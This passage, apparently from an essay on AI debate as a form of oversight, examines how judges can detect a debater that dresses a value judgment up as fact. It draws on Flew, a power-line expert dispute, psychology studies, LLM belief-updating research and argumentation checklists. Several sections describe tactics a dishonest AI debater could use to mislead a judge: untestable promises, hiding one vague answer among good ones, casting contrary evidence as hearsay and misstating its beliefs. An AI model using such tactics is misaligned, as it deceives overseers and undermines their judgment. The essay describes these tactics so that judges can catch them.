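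The experimenter read the debates that judges got right without questions but wrong with them. One of the two main causes, found in about 60% of the large judge's cases, was that the checking model answered "no" when the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a group had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment and didn't mention a dispute, so the checking model should have answered "not addressed", but it answered "no", which made the honest debater look like a liar. A better checker might prevent many of these errors.

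The other cause accounted for about 80% of the small judge's cases. The judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, got a "yes", and wrongly concluded that the dishonest side had the better argument.

Debater A could benefit from this second mistake. A judge who confirms that the tool raised 900 false alarms may trust A's conclusion more, although the check doesn't establish whether 900 is too many. The experiment didn't include disputes about values, and its judges checked claims against a text instead of questioning the debaters, so its results don't show how often this would happen. But a triage judge with only one question would learn more by asking A how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one missed patient.

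## Asking what evidence would change a claim

A judge can ask how many false alarms are worth accepting only after noticing that the argument depends on that number. Without any such insight, a judge could ask of any claim, "What evidence would make you withdraw this?" A debater's ability to name such evidence doesn't reliably show that the claim is factual, and the absence of any evidence that would count against it doesn't reliably show that it is a value judgment. But the question can make a vague claim testable, and a more precise version can expose a hidden value premise.

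### Flew's challenge

The question comes from the philosophy of religion. *Theology and Falsification* (Flew, 1968; first published 1950–51) describes two explorers who find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One believes a gardener tends it. They keep watch, put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but no gardener appears. The believer then says the gardener is invisible, has no scent and doesn't feel electric shocks. The other explorer asks how such a gardener differs from no gardener at all.

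Flew argued that to assert something is to deny its opposite. Anything that would count against a statement is part of what it denies, so a statement that nothing could count against asserts nothing. In Flew's view, the believer began with a real claim but kept qualifying it until nothing was left, which he called "death by a thousand qualifications". He ended by asking the other contributors to the discussion what would have to happen to disprove God's love or existence.

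Flew considered only people who mean to state a fact when they use religious sentences. He set aside those who use them as "concealed ethics", and he was not trying to detect value judgments. A value claim that fails his test can still be reasonable and important. For example, no trial could refute "missing an urgent patient is bad", but the triage decision depends on it.

Probabilities allow a more exact version of the question. For a claim and a possible piece of evidence *E* in its favor:

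sensitivity = P(claim given *E*) − P(claim given not *E*)

Suppose Debater B says that next year the tool will miss fewer urgent patients than the nurses will. B would be 95% sure of this if a second trial agreed with the first and 20% sure if it didn't. The claim's sensitivity to the second trial's result is the difference, 0.75.

The judge can also check whether B's numbers fit together. B's confidence now should be the average of those two figures, weighted by how likely B thinks each result is. If B is 90% sure now, B must think there is about a 93% chance that the second trial will agree. If B also says the trial could go either way, the numbers conflict, because even odds would make B only 57.5% sure.

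### The power-line experts

Mazur tried to get testable claims from opposing experts who had been arguing since 1974 about whether the electromagnetic fields of high-voltage power lines were dangerous. Mazur, Marino and Becker describe how protesters in upstate New York and Minnesota were fighting new lines, partly over health and partly over the forced purchase of farmland. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, of a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, were the main technical critics. Four other experts had argued that the fields were not hazardous.

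Mazur wrote to all six as a neutral referee and asked them to help list the facts in dispute. This was a trial run for a "science court", a proposed procedure in which scientists would judge factual disputes. Only Marino and Becker supplied a list. It had three claims, and the other side criticized it.

| Claim | Why nobody could refute it |
|---|---|
| Extremely low-frequency fields can cause biological effects in people | An opponent would have to prove that they cannot cause any effect, and "biological effects" covers a huge range |
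| The fields of high-voltage lines are likely to do so | The claim gives no criterion for "likely" |
| No effect that is likely to occur can be shown to be nonhazardous | An opponent would have to prove that no hazard exists |

Marino and Becker then wrote a new list. It predicted that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a specified 765-kilovolt line would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in four ways:

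- growth, measured by changes in height and weight, for example
- biological stress, measured by indicators such as blood pressure and by stress-related diseases
- the working of the nervous and cardiovascular systems, measured by brain and heart recordings, among other tests
- behavior, measured by reaction time, short-term memory and similar abilities.

An opponent could now refute the claims by comparing exposed and unexposed people and finding no more difference than chance would produce. The word "nonhazardous", a thick term like "safe", was also gone, so the experts could discuss what the fields do to people separately from how much risk is acceptable.

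One of the four opposing experts still found the list "almost impossible to judge". He wanted a definite field strength and exposure time. He also suggested a complete list of growth measures, because height and weight were only examples, and Marino and Becker could ask for others if neither differed. Two other experts thought the claims were specific enough to disagree with, and the fourth did not comment.

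The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding. Marino and Becker had thought one of their opponents considered biological effects from weak fields impossible, but he told Mazur that he did not. The two sides had been in almost no direct contact for three years and had never compared their positions point by point.

The experts who defended the lines then refused to debate. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science", and another feared that a debate would give Marino's arguments undeserved credit. Mazur concluded that they had little reason to enter a debate that was more likely to help the other side.

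This was one informal trial with six experts. The two critics whose list improved also coauthored the account that calls the trial largely successful, though Mazur says he worked independently of them during the exercise. Nobody measured whether outsiders judged the dispute better with the second list.

AI developers can require a model to continue a debate, so outright refusal is less of a problem. But a debater can still give vague answers when clear ones would hurt its case. Mazur could not penalize the experts for vagueness, while a debate judge could disregard a claim until the debater makes it testable.

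### Why the plain question is a poor detector

The first two claims on the original power-line list were untestable as written but were not value judgments, so a judge who treated every untestable claim as a value judgment would have misclassified them. Other factual claims are already so certain that no feasible study would make a sensible person doubt them, such as the claim that there are four primes up to 10.

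The opposite mistake matters more for relabeling. If a judge asks Debater A what would make A withdraw "the tool is not safe enough", A can answer that a new version with only 300 false alarms would be enough. That is a good answer, because the tool would then raise no more false alarms than the nurses and miss fewer urgent patients. A might be 95% sure of the claim at 900 false alarms and 5% sure at 300, which gives a sensitivity of 0.90. By this measure, A's claim looks more factual than B's prediction about next year.

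| Claim | Would feasible evidence change it? | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| The tool will miss fewer than 50 of the next 1,000 urgent patients | Yes | Prediction |
| The tool is not safe enough | Yes | Verdict that depends on a value premise |
| There are four primes up to 10 | No | Mathematical fact |
| Astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969 | Hardly | Historical fact |
| Missing an urgent patient is bad | No | Value judgment |

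A verdict compares a measurement with a standard, so it changes whenever the measurement crosses the standard. Asking what evidence would change the verdict tests the measurement but not the standard.

Even the value premise can change with the facts. If the hospital found that false alarms delay other patients by two minutes instead of an hour, Debater A might reasonably accept more false alarms to avoid one missed patient.

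### Giving both sides the same facts

The residual-disagreement test is to ask whether the two sides would still disagree if they accepted all the same measurements. In the triage debate, both sides already accept the same measurements and still disagree, which suggests that they differ over values.

The judge can learn more by varying the measurements and seeing where each debater's verdict changes. Suppose the tool still misses 40 urgent patients and the nurses 60, but the tool's false alarms vary. If one missed patient is as bad as *w* false alarms, the tool does less harm than the nurses when it raises fewer than 300 + 20*w* false alarms. The verdict therefore changes at 700 false alarms with A's weight of 20 and at 1,300 with B's weight of 50.

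| The tool's false alarms | Debater A | Debater B |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 700 | Adopt | Adopt |
| Between 700 and 1,300 | Reject | Adopt |
| More than 1,300 | Reject | Reject |

The trial found 900, so the debaters' difference in values decides the verdict. If it had found 600, they would still have that difference, but the judge could ignore it.

A better evidence question is "What is the highest number of false alarms at which you would accept the tool?" A would have to answer 700, which shows that A gives one missed patient the same weight as 20 false alarms. If asked only "What would change your mind?", A could truthfully answer "300 false alarms" without revealing that standard.

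The test can make a factual dispute look like a value dispute when the two sides draw different conclusions from the same data. Suppose that before the trial, A thought there was a 10% chance that the tool would miss fewer urgent patients than the nurses in everyday use, and B thought there was a 60% chance. Both agree that the trial's results are four times as likely if the tool does miss fewer than if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities, A should now be about 31% sure and B about 86% sure, so they still disagree about a fact even though they both accept every measurement.

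Scientists often disagree in this way. *Making Sense of Non-Factual Disagreement in Science* (Weinberger and Bradley, 2020) examines disputes that are ultimately about method rather than facts about the subject itself, and notes that it is often hard to identify what such a dispute is about. The triage debaters might likewise argue over whether a trial with volunteer nurses provides any evidence about a normal night shift.

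The judge can exclude such disputes by asking the debaters to assume the outcomes as well as the data. For example, the judge could ask, "Suppose you both knew that next year the tool would miss 40 urgent patients and raise 900 false alarms, and the nurses would miss 60 and raise 300. Would you still disagree?" If they no longer disagree, the dispute was about prediction or method, which may include how much evidence is enough.

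Debate creates another difficulty because Debater A wins by opposing the tool, and so has a reason to report disagreement whatever the facts. The judge could ask fresh copies of A, which have not seen the debate, for a verdict on the tool at 300 false alarms, 400, 500 and so on. If a copy rejects the tool even at 300, B can point out that no weight on missed patients can justify that verdict.

### When people retreat from evidence

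Research suggests that whether people call an issue factual can depend on whether the facts favor them. *The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability* (Friesen, Campbell and Kay, 2015) reports four experiments on beliefs that evidence cannot test. Two of the researchers give the sample sizes in Scientific American's *Why People "Fly from Facts"*.

In one experiment, 174 Americans who supported or opposed same-sex marriage read supposed scientific findings that favored or contradicted their side. On both sides, people were more likely to call the issue a matter of moral opinion after reading unfavorable findings, and a matter of fact after reading favorable ones.

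Another experiment had 117 religious participants. Some read that the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, removed society's need for God. Afterward, highly religious people relied more on reasons that no evidence could test, such as the idea that a moral life requires God, than on archaeological or scientific ones.

This retreat is the reverse of relabeling, and one debater could do both in the same debate. Before new evidence appears, a judge should therefore ask what kind of claim the debater is making and where its switching point lies.

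Changing arguments doesn't prove bad faith, however. Friesen cites a journalist who observed that opponents of President Obama's health law first predicted failures, such as soaring premiums, and later objected on principle to spending other people's money. Some of them may have held the principle all along and mentioned it only when the practical argument failed.

The third experiment gives some reason to think asking about evidence helps. The researchers reminded about half of 179 Americans that anyone could check much of Obama's record, such as job creation. The gap between supporters' and opponents' ratings of his performance was about 40% smaller among people who got the reminder. However, the experiment measured how extreme the ratings were, not how accurate. The participants also weren't paid or trained to win a debate.

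Values can also change what people believe about the facts. In *What Dilemma?*, Liu and Ditto (2013) surveyed visitors to a psychology website about the death penalty, harsh interrogation, stem cell research and teaching about condoms. Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* puts the number of participants at 1,567. They rated how wrong each practice would be even if it achieved its aims, then estimated its costs and benefits. The more wrong they thought a practice was regardless of its results, the fewer benefits and the more costs they expected from it.

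A survey alone can't show whether moral views shape factual beliefs or the reverse. Liu and Ditto therefore also ran an experiment, which Liu, Wojcik and Ditto describe in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*. Participants read an essay that called the death penalty either inherently right or inherently wrong and didn't mention its effects. Those who read that it was wrong came to think that it prevented less crime and led to more executions of innocent people. Those who read that it was right moved the other way. The Cultural Cognition Project notes that the link between moral and factual beliefs in the survey was somewhat stronger among conservatives, but that the difference was modest and liberals showed the link too.

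*What is right is right*, by Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, uses "factualization" to mean building descriptive-sounding justifications for moral judgments. It resembles relabeling, except that the person may sincerely believe the result. If Debater A convinces a human judge that false alarms are an outrage, the judge may also come to believe that the tool misses more patients than it does. The dispute would then look factual, although a value judgment had caused it. One way to separate the two is to hold the facts fixed, as the survey does with the phrase "even if it achieved its aims", and ask only about the value.

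### Whether language models can answer the question

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to asking what evidence would change a claim. They asked seven language models to make predictions, such as whether a patient had heart disease given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. They then asked each model what would have to be different for it to predict the opposite. They had collected each model's predictions for every possible combination of values, so they knew which changes would reverse its prediction.

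The models usually named a change that worked but was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 always named a change that reversed its prediction, but on heart disease the change went past the switching point by an average of half the full range of the data. When asked what would raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest possible house 46% of the time. Debater A's "300 false alarms" is the same kind of answer.

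Asking for the smallest sufficient change did not solve the problem, because the models then named changes that were too small. On the income prediction task, the share of answers that reversed the prediction fell from 97% to 36%. On average, models found the exact smallest change 15% of the time. If debaters are as inaccurate, A might honestly say "850 false alarms" when its verdict changes at 700. The remedy is to check the verdict at each number with fresh copies, as Mayne and colleagues did.

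Larger models may be better at identifying what would change their answers. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten models rewrite movie reviews and short inference problems so that their own answers would change. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues, who also measured whether the change was as small as possible, found no clear link with general ability. Kalyvas and colleagues also found that telling a model to identify its key reasons first made its edits look more sensible to people but less likely to reverse its answer, so a judge should not assume that a plausible explanation is accurate.

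Developers can also measure sensitivity directly by giving a model the evidence and asking for a new probability. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, did this with everyday inferences, such as whether it has rained when the ground is wet. Each inference came with one sentence that should raise the model's confidence and one that should lower it. In all 15 model configurations, including some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2026 models, confidence moved in the right direction by an average of 16 to 29 percentage points. That is half the gap between the two final estimates, so the full gap, which is the equivalent of sensitivity, is about 0.32 to 0.58.

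Confidence moved 2 to 9 points less in 13 of the 15 configurations when "someone said that" introduced the evidence instead of "here is something else you learned". Discounting hearsay is reasonable, but a debater could exploit it to make a claim look less sensitive to contrary evidence by describing that evidence as a rumor. Jhang had no human standard for how far each estimate should move, and so doesn't say whether the models moved too much or too little.

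A model's earlier answers can also affect its later ones. In Zeng and Zhang's *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), models estimated the risk that an intensive-care patient would soon need a ventilator. Telling a model that its previous estimate had been 90% instead of 10% raised its new estimate by 26 points, although the patient's data were the same. Strong signs of worsening raised estimates by 45 points, while matching signs of improvement lowered them by only 26. These experiments used a small model, Qwen3-8B. The results suggest measuring sensitivity in a fresh context and with evidence in both directions. Otherwise, bad news about the triage tool might seem to matter more than good news.

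*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's current belief predicts which way that belief will change. It should not, because a rational reasoner who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today. The study compared each model's belief before and after reasoning about forecasts, paper reviews and value-laden questions from ChangeMyView. Models tended to move further toward the side they already favored, including when they debated copies of themselves. The direction of the error seems to depend on the task, since *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models searching for the best biochemical candidate overreacted to new data instead of clinging to their starting beliefs.

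Some evidence suggests that ability helps here as well. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models followed the theorem more closely. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that in the early rounds of strategic games, a model's measured internal updates were closer to Bayes' theorem than the updates it stated. A debater's answer about what evidence would change a claim is also a stated belief, and the debater has reasons to misstate it.

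Models can also change their answers without being given any evidence. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) used social pressure and general skepticism to challenge well-established facts. In some conversations, models abandoned these facts or suspended judgment on them, even when the fact was simple arithmetic, although some newer models resisted longer. So if a model withdraws a claim under questioning, that doesn't show that the claim was open to evidence.

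### Answers that only look testable

A dishonest debater can name evidence that nobody will ever gather. Debater A might promise to withdraw "not safe enough" if a 30-year study of every hospital in the country found no harm. The claim then has high sensitivity but is in no danger. Let *q* be the chance that anyone learns the result and *S* the sensitivity. On average, the evidence will move A's confidence by

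2 × *q* × P(*E*) × (1 − P(*E*)) × *S*

If a claim has a sensitivity (*S*) of 0.90, both results are equally likely, and there is a 1% chance that anyone does the study, the expected movement is 0.0045, less than half a percentage point. A claim with a sensitivity of only 0.60 has an expected movement of 0.30, with the same even odds, if the hospital will check its next 1,000 urgent patients anyway. The judge should therefore ask who could collect the evidence and by when.

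Wording can protect a claim from evidence just as well. Mazur, Marino and Becker quote a scientist's claim that supersonic aircraft would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent". Any reduction would confirm this claim, though it looks precise. They also imagine an opponent of apple juice who says that five gallons a year is harmful. To refute this, defenders would have to rule out every possible illness, and a report that found no harm might still leave people uneasy. Debater A can do the same by offering to withdraw the claim once B proves that the tool cannot hurt anyone. The judge should reject any test that the nurses would also fail.

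Debater A can also name evidence for a nearby factual claim instead of the disputed one. Suppose A says, "I would withdraw it if the tool raised no more false alarms than the nurses." This is a clear and feasible test of whether the tool raises more false alarms, but B already accepts that it does. The judge can catch the substitution by granting the evidence and asking whether the original claim follows. Here it doesn't, because the value premise is still missing.

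An appeal to expert consensus is harder to handle. A may offer to withdraw the claim if most emergency doctors called the tool safe. The hospital could run that survey in a week, and the result should count as some evidence, because doctors know things about waiting and missed diagnoses that the judge doesn't. The judge can apply the residual-disagreement test by asking whether patients' representatives who accepted everything the doctors know would still prefer a different balance of errors. If they would, the survey reflects the doctors' values, and A should present the facts the doctors rely on and separately defend the weight given to each kind of error.

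Debaters can also misuse the evidence question against honest opponents. Debater A could ask debater B what evidence would convince B that 40 is not less than 60. When B answers that nothing would, A could claim that B's case rests on faith. A could also use up B's turns by asking the same question about other certain facts. A rule that exempts arithmetic and any claim both sides accept would stop most of these questions.

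A debater who is losing on the facts may say that the two sides just have different values. A judge can sometimes refute this with arithmetic. Suppose a later trial found that the tool missed 80 urgent patients and raised 900 false alarms, while the nurses still missed 60 and raised 300. The tool would be worse on both counts, so it would lose however the judge weighed missed patients against false alarms. If Debater B still called the dispute a difference in values, the judge could ask B what other benefit, such as lower cost, would outweigh both harms.

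## Critical-question checklists and the PARMENIDES system

Asking debaters where their verdicts would switch works only if the judge thinks to ask. A checklist could supply the right questions in advance. Argumentation theorists have written such lists for common patterns of argument. A group at the University of Liverpool built one into a website where citizens could examine a government's case for war.

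### Schemes and their questions

An argumentation scheme is a common pattern of argument, and its critical questions test the pattern's weak points. Cartwright, Atkinson and Bench-Capon explain one example, argument from expert opinion, in *Supporting Argument in e-Democracy*. Under this scheme, a claim is plausibly true if an expert in the relevant field makes it. Two of the critical questions are whether the person is a genuine expert and whether they really made the claim. The scheme creates only a presumption, which no longer holds if the arguer can't answer a critical question satisfactorily.

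The philosopher Douglas Walton described a scheme for arguments about what to do, in which someone has a goal, an action would achieve it, and so they ought to take that action. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2006), in *Computational Representation of Practical Argument*, thought the word "goal" was ambiguous. In their example, a person in Liverpool plans to take a train to London to see a friend who is about to leave for Australia. The goal could be to reach London on time, to see the friend, or to honor the friendship. Driving would also achieve the first, and meeting at Heathrow Airport would achieve the second. For the third, a phone call and an apology might be enough.

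They therefore divided an argument for an action into five parts:

- R, the current circumstances
- A, the proposed action
- S, the new circumstances that the action would produce
- G, the goal, which is the feature of S that people want
- V, the value that the goal promotes.

People often leave out parts of an argument. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney point out in *Justifying Practical Reasoning* that "We should invade Iraq to depose Saddam" doesn't state a value. Omitting the value can help the speaker, because listeners may supply their own. An opponent may also waste effort by guessing the wrong one. For example, replying that Iraq has no weapons of mass destruction won't affect someone who wants to depose Saddam for another reason.

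Requiring debaters to fill in all five parts makes a missing value premise easy to see. Debater A's original case against the triage tool includes an action and many circumstances, but the value, V, is blank.

### The sixteen questions

Atkinson and colleagues expanded Walton's four critical questions to sixteen. They fall into four groups.

| What they test | Questions |
|---|---|
| Facts and possibility (7) | Are the circumstances as described? Would the action have the stated consequences? Would it achieve the goal? Are the circumstances, action, consequences and goal each possible? |
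| Link between goal and value (1) | Does the goal promote the value? |
| The value itself (1) | Is the value legitimate? |
| Alternatives and side effects (7) | Could something else produce the same consequences, achieve the same goal or promote the same value? Does the action have a side effect that harms this value, or another one? Does it promote another value? Does it rule out an action that would promote another value? |

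In *Value-based Argumentation*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon include a seventeenth question, which is whether other people could act in ways that change the result. For example, triage staff who hear many false alarms might start to ignore the tool.

Atkinson and colleagues sort the questions differently. They treat the link between goal and value as a factual question that an investigation could settle. They class the legitimacy of the value as "representation", along with other disputes about language and logic, because they assume that the participants have already agreed on such things. This way of sorting may suit software agents with a shared vocabulary, but it would be risky in a debate. Whether fewer false alarms promote "safety" depends partly on what the debaters count as safe, so a judge who treated the question as purely empirical could miss a value premise.

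### The triage argument in five parts

Debater A's argument might look like this:

- R: The nurses miss 60 of 1,000 urgent patients and raise 300 false alarms.
- A: The hospital should reject the tool and keep the nurses.
- S: There will be 600 fewer false alarms than with the tool, and 20 more missed patients.
- G: Patients will face fewer false alarms.
- V: This promotes patient safety.

A can easily answer the seven questions about facts, since both sides accept the trial. Fewer false alarms probably do improve safety by shortening waits. Nobody will deny that patient safety is a legitimate value, so asking whether it is one doesn't help either.

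The useful question is whether the action has a side effect that harms the same value. To answer it, Debater A has to admit that keeping the nurses means missing 20 more urgent patients, which the phrase "not safe enough" concealed. If A had named "short waits" as the value, the question about harm to other values would have brought out the same fact. Debater B would likewise have to admit that the tool raises 600 more false alarms.

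The judge now knows there is a trade-off, but no question on the list covers how much of one value is worth giving up for another. All seventeen can be answered "yes" or "no". The formal version of the scheme records only whether a goal promotes a value, harms it or leaves it unchanged, not by how much. To expose the disputed weight, the judge still has to ask at what point each debater's verdict would switch.

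### Leaving the ranking to the audience

In value-based argumentation, each argument promotes a value, and each audience ranks the values. An attack fails if the audience ranks the value of the attacked argument above that of the attacking one. Atkinson and Bench-Capon give the example of Sarah, who can't go on vacation if she buys a new car. If Sarah prefers the vacation, she can ignore this objection to it and keep her old car, while a car enthusiast would cancel the trip.

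The approach draws on the philosopher John Searle's view that perfectly rational people with perfect information can still disagree because their values differ. It can show which preference a decision depends on. In one example, a government considers speed cameras, which would save lives but intrude on privacy. It can't afford the alternative, driver education. The government should install the cameras if the audience ranks life above privacy, and do nothing if the audience ranks privacy higher.

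A ranking is much cruder than a weight, however, as the triage debate shows. If both debaters name "patient safety" as their value, the judge can't use a ranking to choose between their arguments without first splitting safety into two values, such as catching urgent patients and avoiding needless waits.

An audience that put catching urgent patients first would then accept the tool at 900 false alarms, but it would also accept it at 9,000, a false alarm for every non-urgent patient. An audience that put short waits first would reject the tool even if it caught every urgent patient and raised only 301 false alarms, one more than the nurses. Neither debater holds such an extreme view, since A's verdict changes at 700 false alarms and B's at 1,300. An audience could change its ranking from case to case, but it would then be weighing the numbers itself, without help from the framework.

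The framework also gives an advantage to value premises that are labeled as facts. Factual arguments carry the value "truth", and every audience must rank truth first so that nobody can reject a fact because they would prefer it to be false. Atkinson and colleagues illustrate this with a patient at risk of blood clots. One software agent proposes doing nothing, which saves money, and assumes that the patient's platelets are not especially sticky. Another agent replies that they are, which defeats the proposal even for an audience that cares most about cost.

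That makes sense for a fact about platelets. But if Debater A got "the tool is not safe enough" accepted as a factual argument, that argument would defeat B's case for every audience, including one that cared far more about missed patients than about false alarms.

### The Iraq debate on the web

The Liverpool group first turned its scheme into a game for two people, with 25 kinds of move. Casual users struggled because choosing the right move was almost as hard as putting an objection into words. *PARMENIDES* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney, 2006) describes a simpler system that led each user through a fixed series of web pages. The system's name stands for "Persuasive ARguMENt In DEmocracieS".

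The example was the 2003 debate over invading Iraq. In *Value-Based Argumentation for Democratic Decision Support*, Atkinson sets out the hypothetical government case that users saw. In it, the government claimed that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, would not disarm voluntarily, ran an oppressive regime, defied the United Nations and threatened his neighbors. An invasion would remove the weapons and restore democracy, among other effects, but would also cause military and civilian casualties. Removing the weapons would promote world security, and restoring democracy would promote human rights.

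Users could accept this case and leave. Those who wanted to challenge it answered questions in the following order.

1. Are these values worth promoting? (Anyone who rejected all of them went straight to the exit page.)
2. Would the desired consequences promote the values, and would any other consequences undermine them?
3. Would an invasion have the stated consequences?
4. Could another action achieve the same consequences?
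5. Is the description of the current situation correct?

On the third page, users could also answer "not applicable". Someone who thought Iraq had no such weapons couldn't sensibly say whether an invasion would remove them. At the end, users could build a case for a different action by entering their own facts, consequences and reasons.

A database stored the answers, so the government could see where people disagreed. It could distinguish people who thought there were no weapons from people who thought Saddam would disarm without an invasion. A yes-or-no poll on the war would have counted both groups together.

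The pages left out the question about harm to other values, because users could raise it when they built their own case. They also had no question about weighing benefits against casualties, so a user could agree both that an invasion would remove the weapons and that it would kill civilians, without having to say how many deaths would be too many.

Atkinson and colleagues wrote that they were satisfied the public could use the system, but they gave no data. In *Political Engagement Through Tools for Argumentation*, Cartwright and Atkinson extended PARMENIDES to other debates, including one on repealing the UK's ban on hunting foxes with dogs. A petition for repeal had gathered 43,867 signatures, but it combined so many complaints that nobody could tell which ones each signatory supported. PARMENIDES separated the complaints into arguments about prosperity, animal welfare, equality, consistency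 and tolerance.

In the published results of the hunting debate, eight users thought that repeal would not create jobs in the countryside and two thought it would, so the software marked the argument from prosperity as defeated. This shows what ten people believed, but not whether repeal would create jobs. Cartwright and Atkinson were still planning large field tests. Tambouris, Dalakiouridou and colleagues later included PARMENIDES in a family of online argument tools that needed thorough evaluation.

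These papers don't test whether the critical questions help people judge an argument better than reading it alone does. Researchers could test this by showing the triage debate to two groups of judges, giving the questions to only one group, and counting how many judges in each noticed the missing premise about 30 false alarms. A third group, given an equally long list of general questions, would show whether any improvement came from the critical questions or just from spending more time on the debate.

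PARMENIDES was also not designed to handle a dishonest author. It left out several critical questions because its designers relied on the government to supply a well-formed argument. In AI debate, the debater who writes the argument may be trying to mislead the judge.

### Value judgments among the circumstances

Even the designers' examples include value judgments among the circumstances. The circumstances in the Iraq example include an "oppressive regime", and those in the hunting example include the claim that the ban "prejudices" people who enjoy hunting. In the speed-camera example, Atkinson and Bench-Capon list "more road deaths than there should be" as part of the current situation. They suggest that a critic could use the first critical question, about whether the circumstances are true, to reply that the number of deaths is acceptable, but this reply accepts the number and disputes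 the standard used to judge it.

The designers had no apparent reason to deceive anyone, so these look like honest cases of relabeling. They show that giving values a separate space on a form doesn't keep value judgments out of the space for facts. The first critical question won't reliably identify them either, because a person who answers "no" may be disputing either the figure or the standard.

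Cartwright and colleagues added a better question, in which the system asks users whether the evidence justifies the statement it supports. In their example, the statement that there is "a high death toll" rests on a Department for Transport report of 2,500 deaths on UK roads in 2006. A user can accept the figure but deny that it counts as high. The question was meant to check that evidence was relevant, but it also separates a measurement from a judgment about it.

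A triage judge could ask whether 900 false alarms justify the words "not safe enough". If Debater A simply says yes, the judge can ask what standard A is using. These questions are worth asking whenever a debater describes data with a word such as "high", "excessive" or "unsafe".

### Arguments that depend on a word

Other schemes deal more directly with wording. The table applies three of them to the triage debate, with questions a judge could ask.

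| Scheme | Triage example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Argument from values | Patient safety is good, and rejecting the tool promotes it, so the hospital should reject the tool. | Who holds this value? What else would they have to give up for it, and how much? |
| Argument from verbal classification | The tool raises 900 false alarms. Anything that raises so many is unsafe. So the tool is unsafe. | Does the tool raise that many? Why should that number make it unsafe? |
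| Argument from persuasive definition | An unsafe tool is one that raises more false alarms than the nurses do. So this tool is unsafe. | Do people normally use the word this way? Does the conclusion still follow without the word? |

Verbal classification is especially useful for detecting relabeling because it requires the debater to state the rule that connects the data to the word. In the triage example, that rule is the second premise, and it contains the value judgment.

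A persuasive definition changes what a word covers while keeping the approval or disapproval it conveys, as with the psychologists' definition of a violent child. The judge can replace the word with its definition. Debater A's argument then becomes "the hospital should reject the tool because it raises more false alarms than the nurses do", which clearly needs another premise.

### Passing the checklist without revealing the premise

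A debater can avoid questions about values by choosing a scheme that has no such questions. Debater A might say, "A leading professor of emergency medicine considers the tool unsafe." If the professor is an expert and did say this, A passes both questions about expert opinion quoted earlier. The judge could ask whether the claim falls within the professor's expertise, but A can reply that safety is part of medicine.

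It would be better to choose the checklist based on the argument's conclusion. A wants the hospital to reject the tool, so A has to complete the five-part scheme for actions, whatever other schemes the argument also uses. Cartwright and colleagues combine schemes similarly, using expert opinion to support one part of a larger argument for an action. The professor's statement could then support a claim about what false alarms do to patients, but A would still have to name a value and answer the questions about side effects.

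Debaters can also answer a question by repeating the disputed claim. If asked why fewer false alarms promote safety, A might say, "Because a tool that raises so many false alarms isn't safe." The Liverpool group's first game allowed players to reject an objection without giving a reason, and the program recorded only that they disagreed. Atkinson and colleagues warned that uncooperative players could use legal moves to prevent any progress. A debate judge should accept an answer only if it adds something that an opponent could dispute, such as a measurement or a standard.

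A long checklist also lets a debater hide one weak answer among many good ones. Debater A could answer fifteen of the sixteen questions carefully and be vague only about side effects. A judge who counted satisfactory answers would give A a score of 94%, even though the vague answer concealed the premise that decides the debate. The judge should therefore ask whether an unanswered question could change the verdict, and give no credit for good answers to questions that nobody disputes.

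Debaters also wouldn't have room to answer the full list. At 40 words each, sixteen answers would take 640 words, more than the roughly 600 that each side had in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. A dishonest debater could make this worse by appealing to more values. The hunting case had five values, and asking all sixteen questions about each would make 80. Most of the answers would be irrelevant to the main disagreement.

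One solution is to let each debater choose two questions for the other to answer, since an opponent often knows where an argument is weakest. Both sides need this right because either may leave out a value premise. PARMENIDES covered only the government's argument, but *Structured Consultation with Argument Graphs* (Gordon, 2013) describes a later polling tool that collects responses to arguments on every side.

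A dishonest debater might waste both questions on minor facts to keep the honest side busy. The judge should therefore always add the question missing from the checklist, which is how much of one value each debater would give up for another.

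## Language models as askers of critical questions

The Liverpool group wrote its checklist before seeing the arguments it would test, and the list lacks the question on which the triage debate depends. A language model could instead read Debater A's argument and write questions about it. The model could be the judge, the opponent or a separate questioner working for the judge. Existing tests measure whether models ask good questions in general, but a good question can still leave a value premise hidden.

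### A benchmark of 5,000 questions

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected 220 short argumentative texts from the 2016 US presidential debates, Reddit, the BBC program *Moral Maze* and a discussion of airline policy. They wrote some questions about each text from argumentation scheme templates and had a language model write others, 4,976 in total. Journalists and fact-checkers then gave each question one of three labels.

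| Label | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | The answer could challenge an argument in the text | 61% |
| Unhelpful | The question is valid, but its answer is unlikely to challenge any argument | 23% |
| Invalid | The question cannot challenge any argument, because it reasons badly, is unrelated, introduces new concepts, is too general or is not critical | 16% |

In the final trial of the guidelines, two annotators labeled the same 250 questions. Their agreement, a kappa of 0.54, was slightly higher than the 0.45 for the people who sorted Reddit posts into fact, value and policy.

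In the test, a model reads a text and writes three questions. The evaluator gives each question the label of a reference question that asks for the same information. The score is the percentage of questions labeled useful. A question that matches no reference counts as not useful, so the scores are probably somewhat too low.

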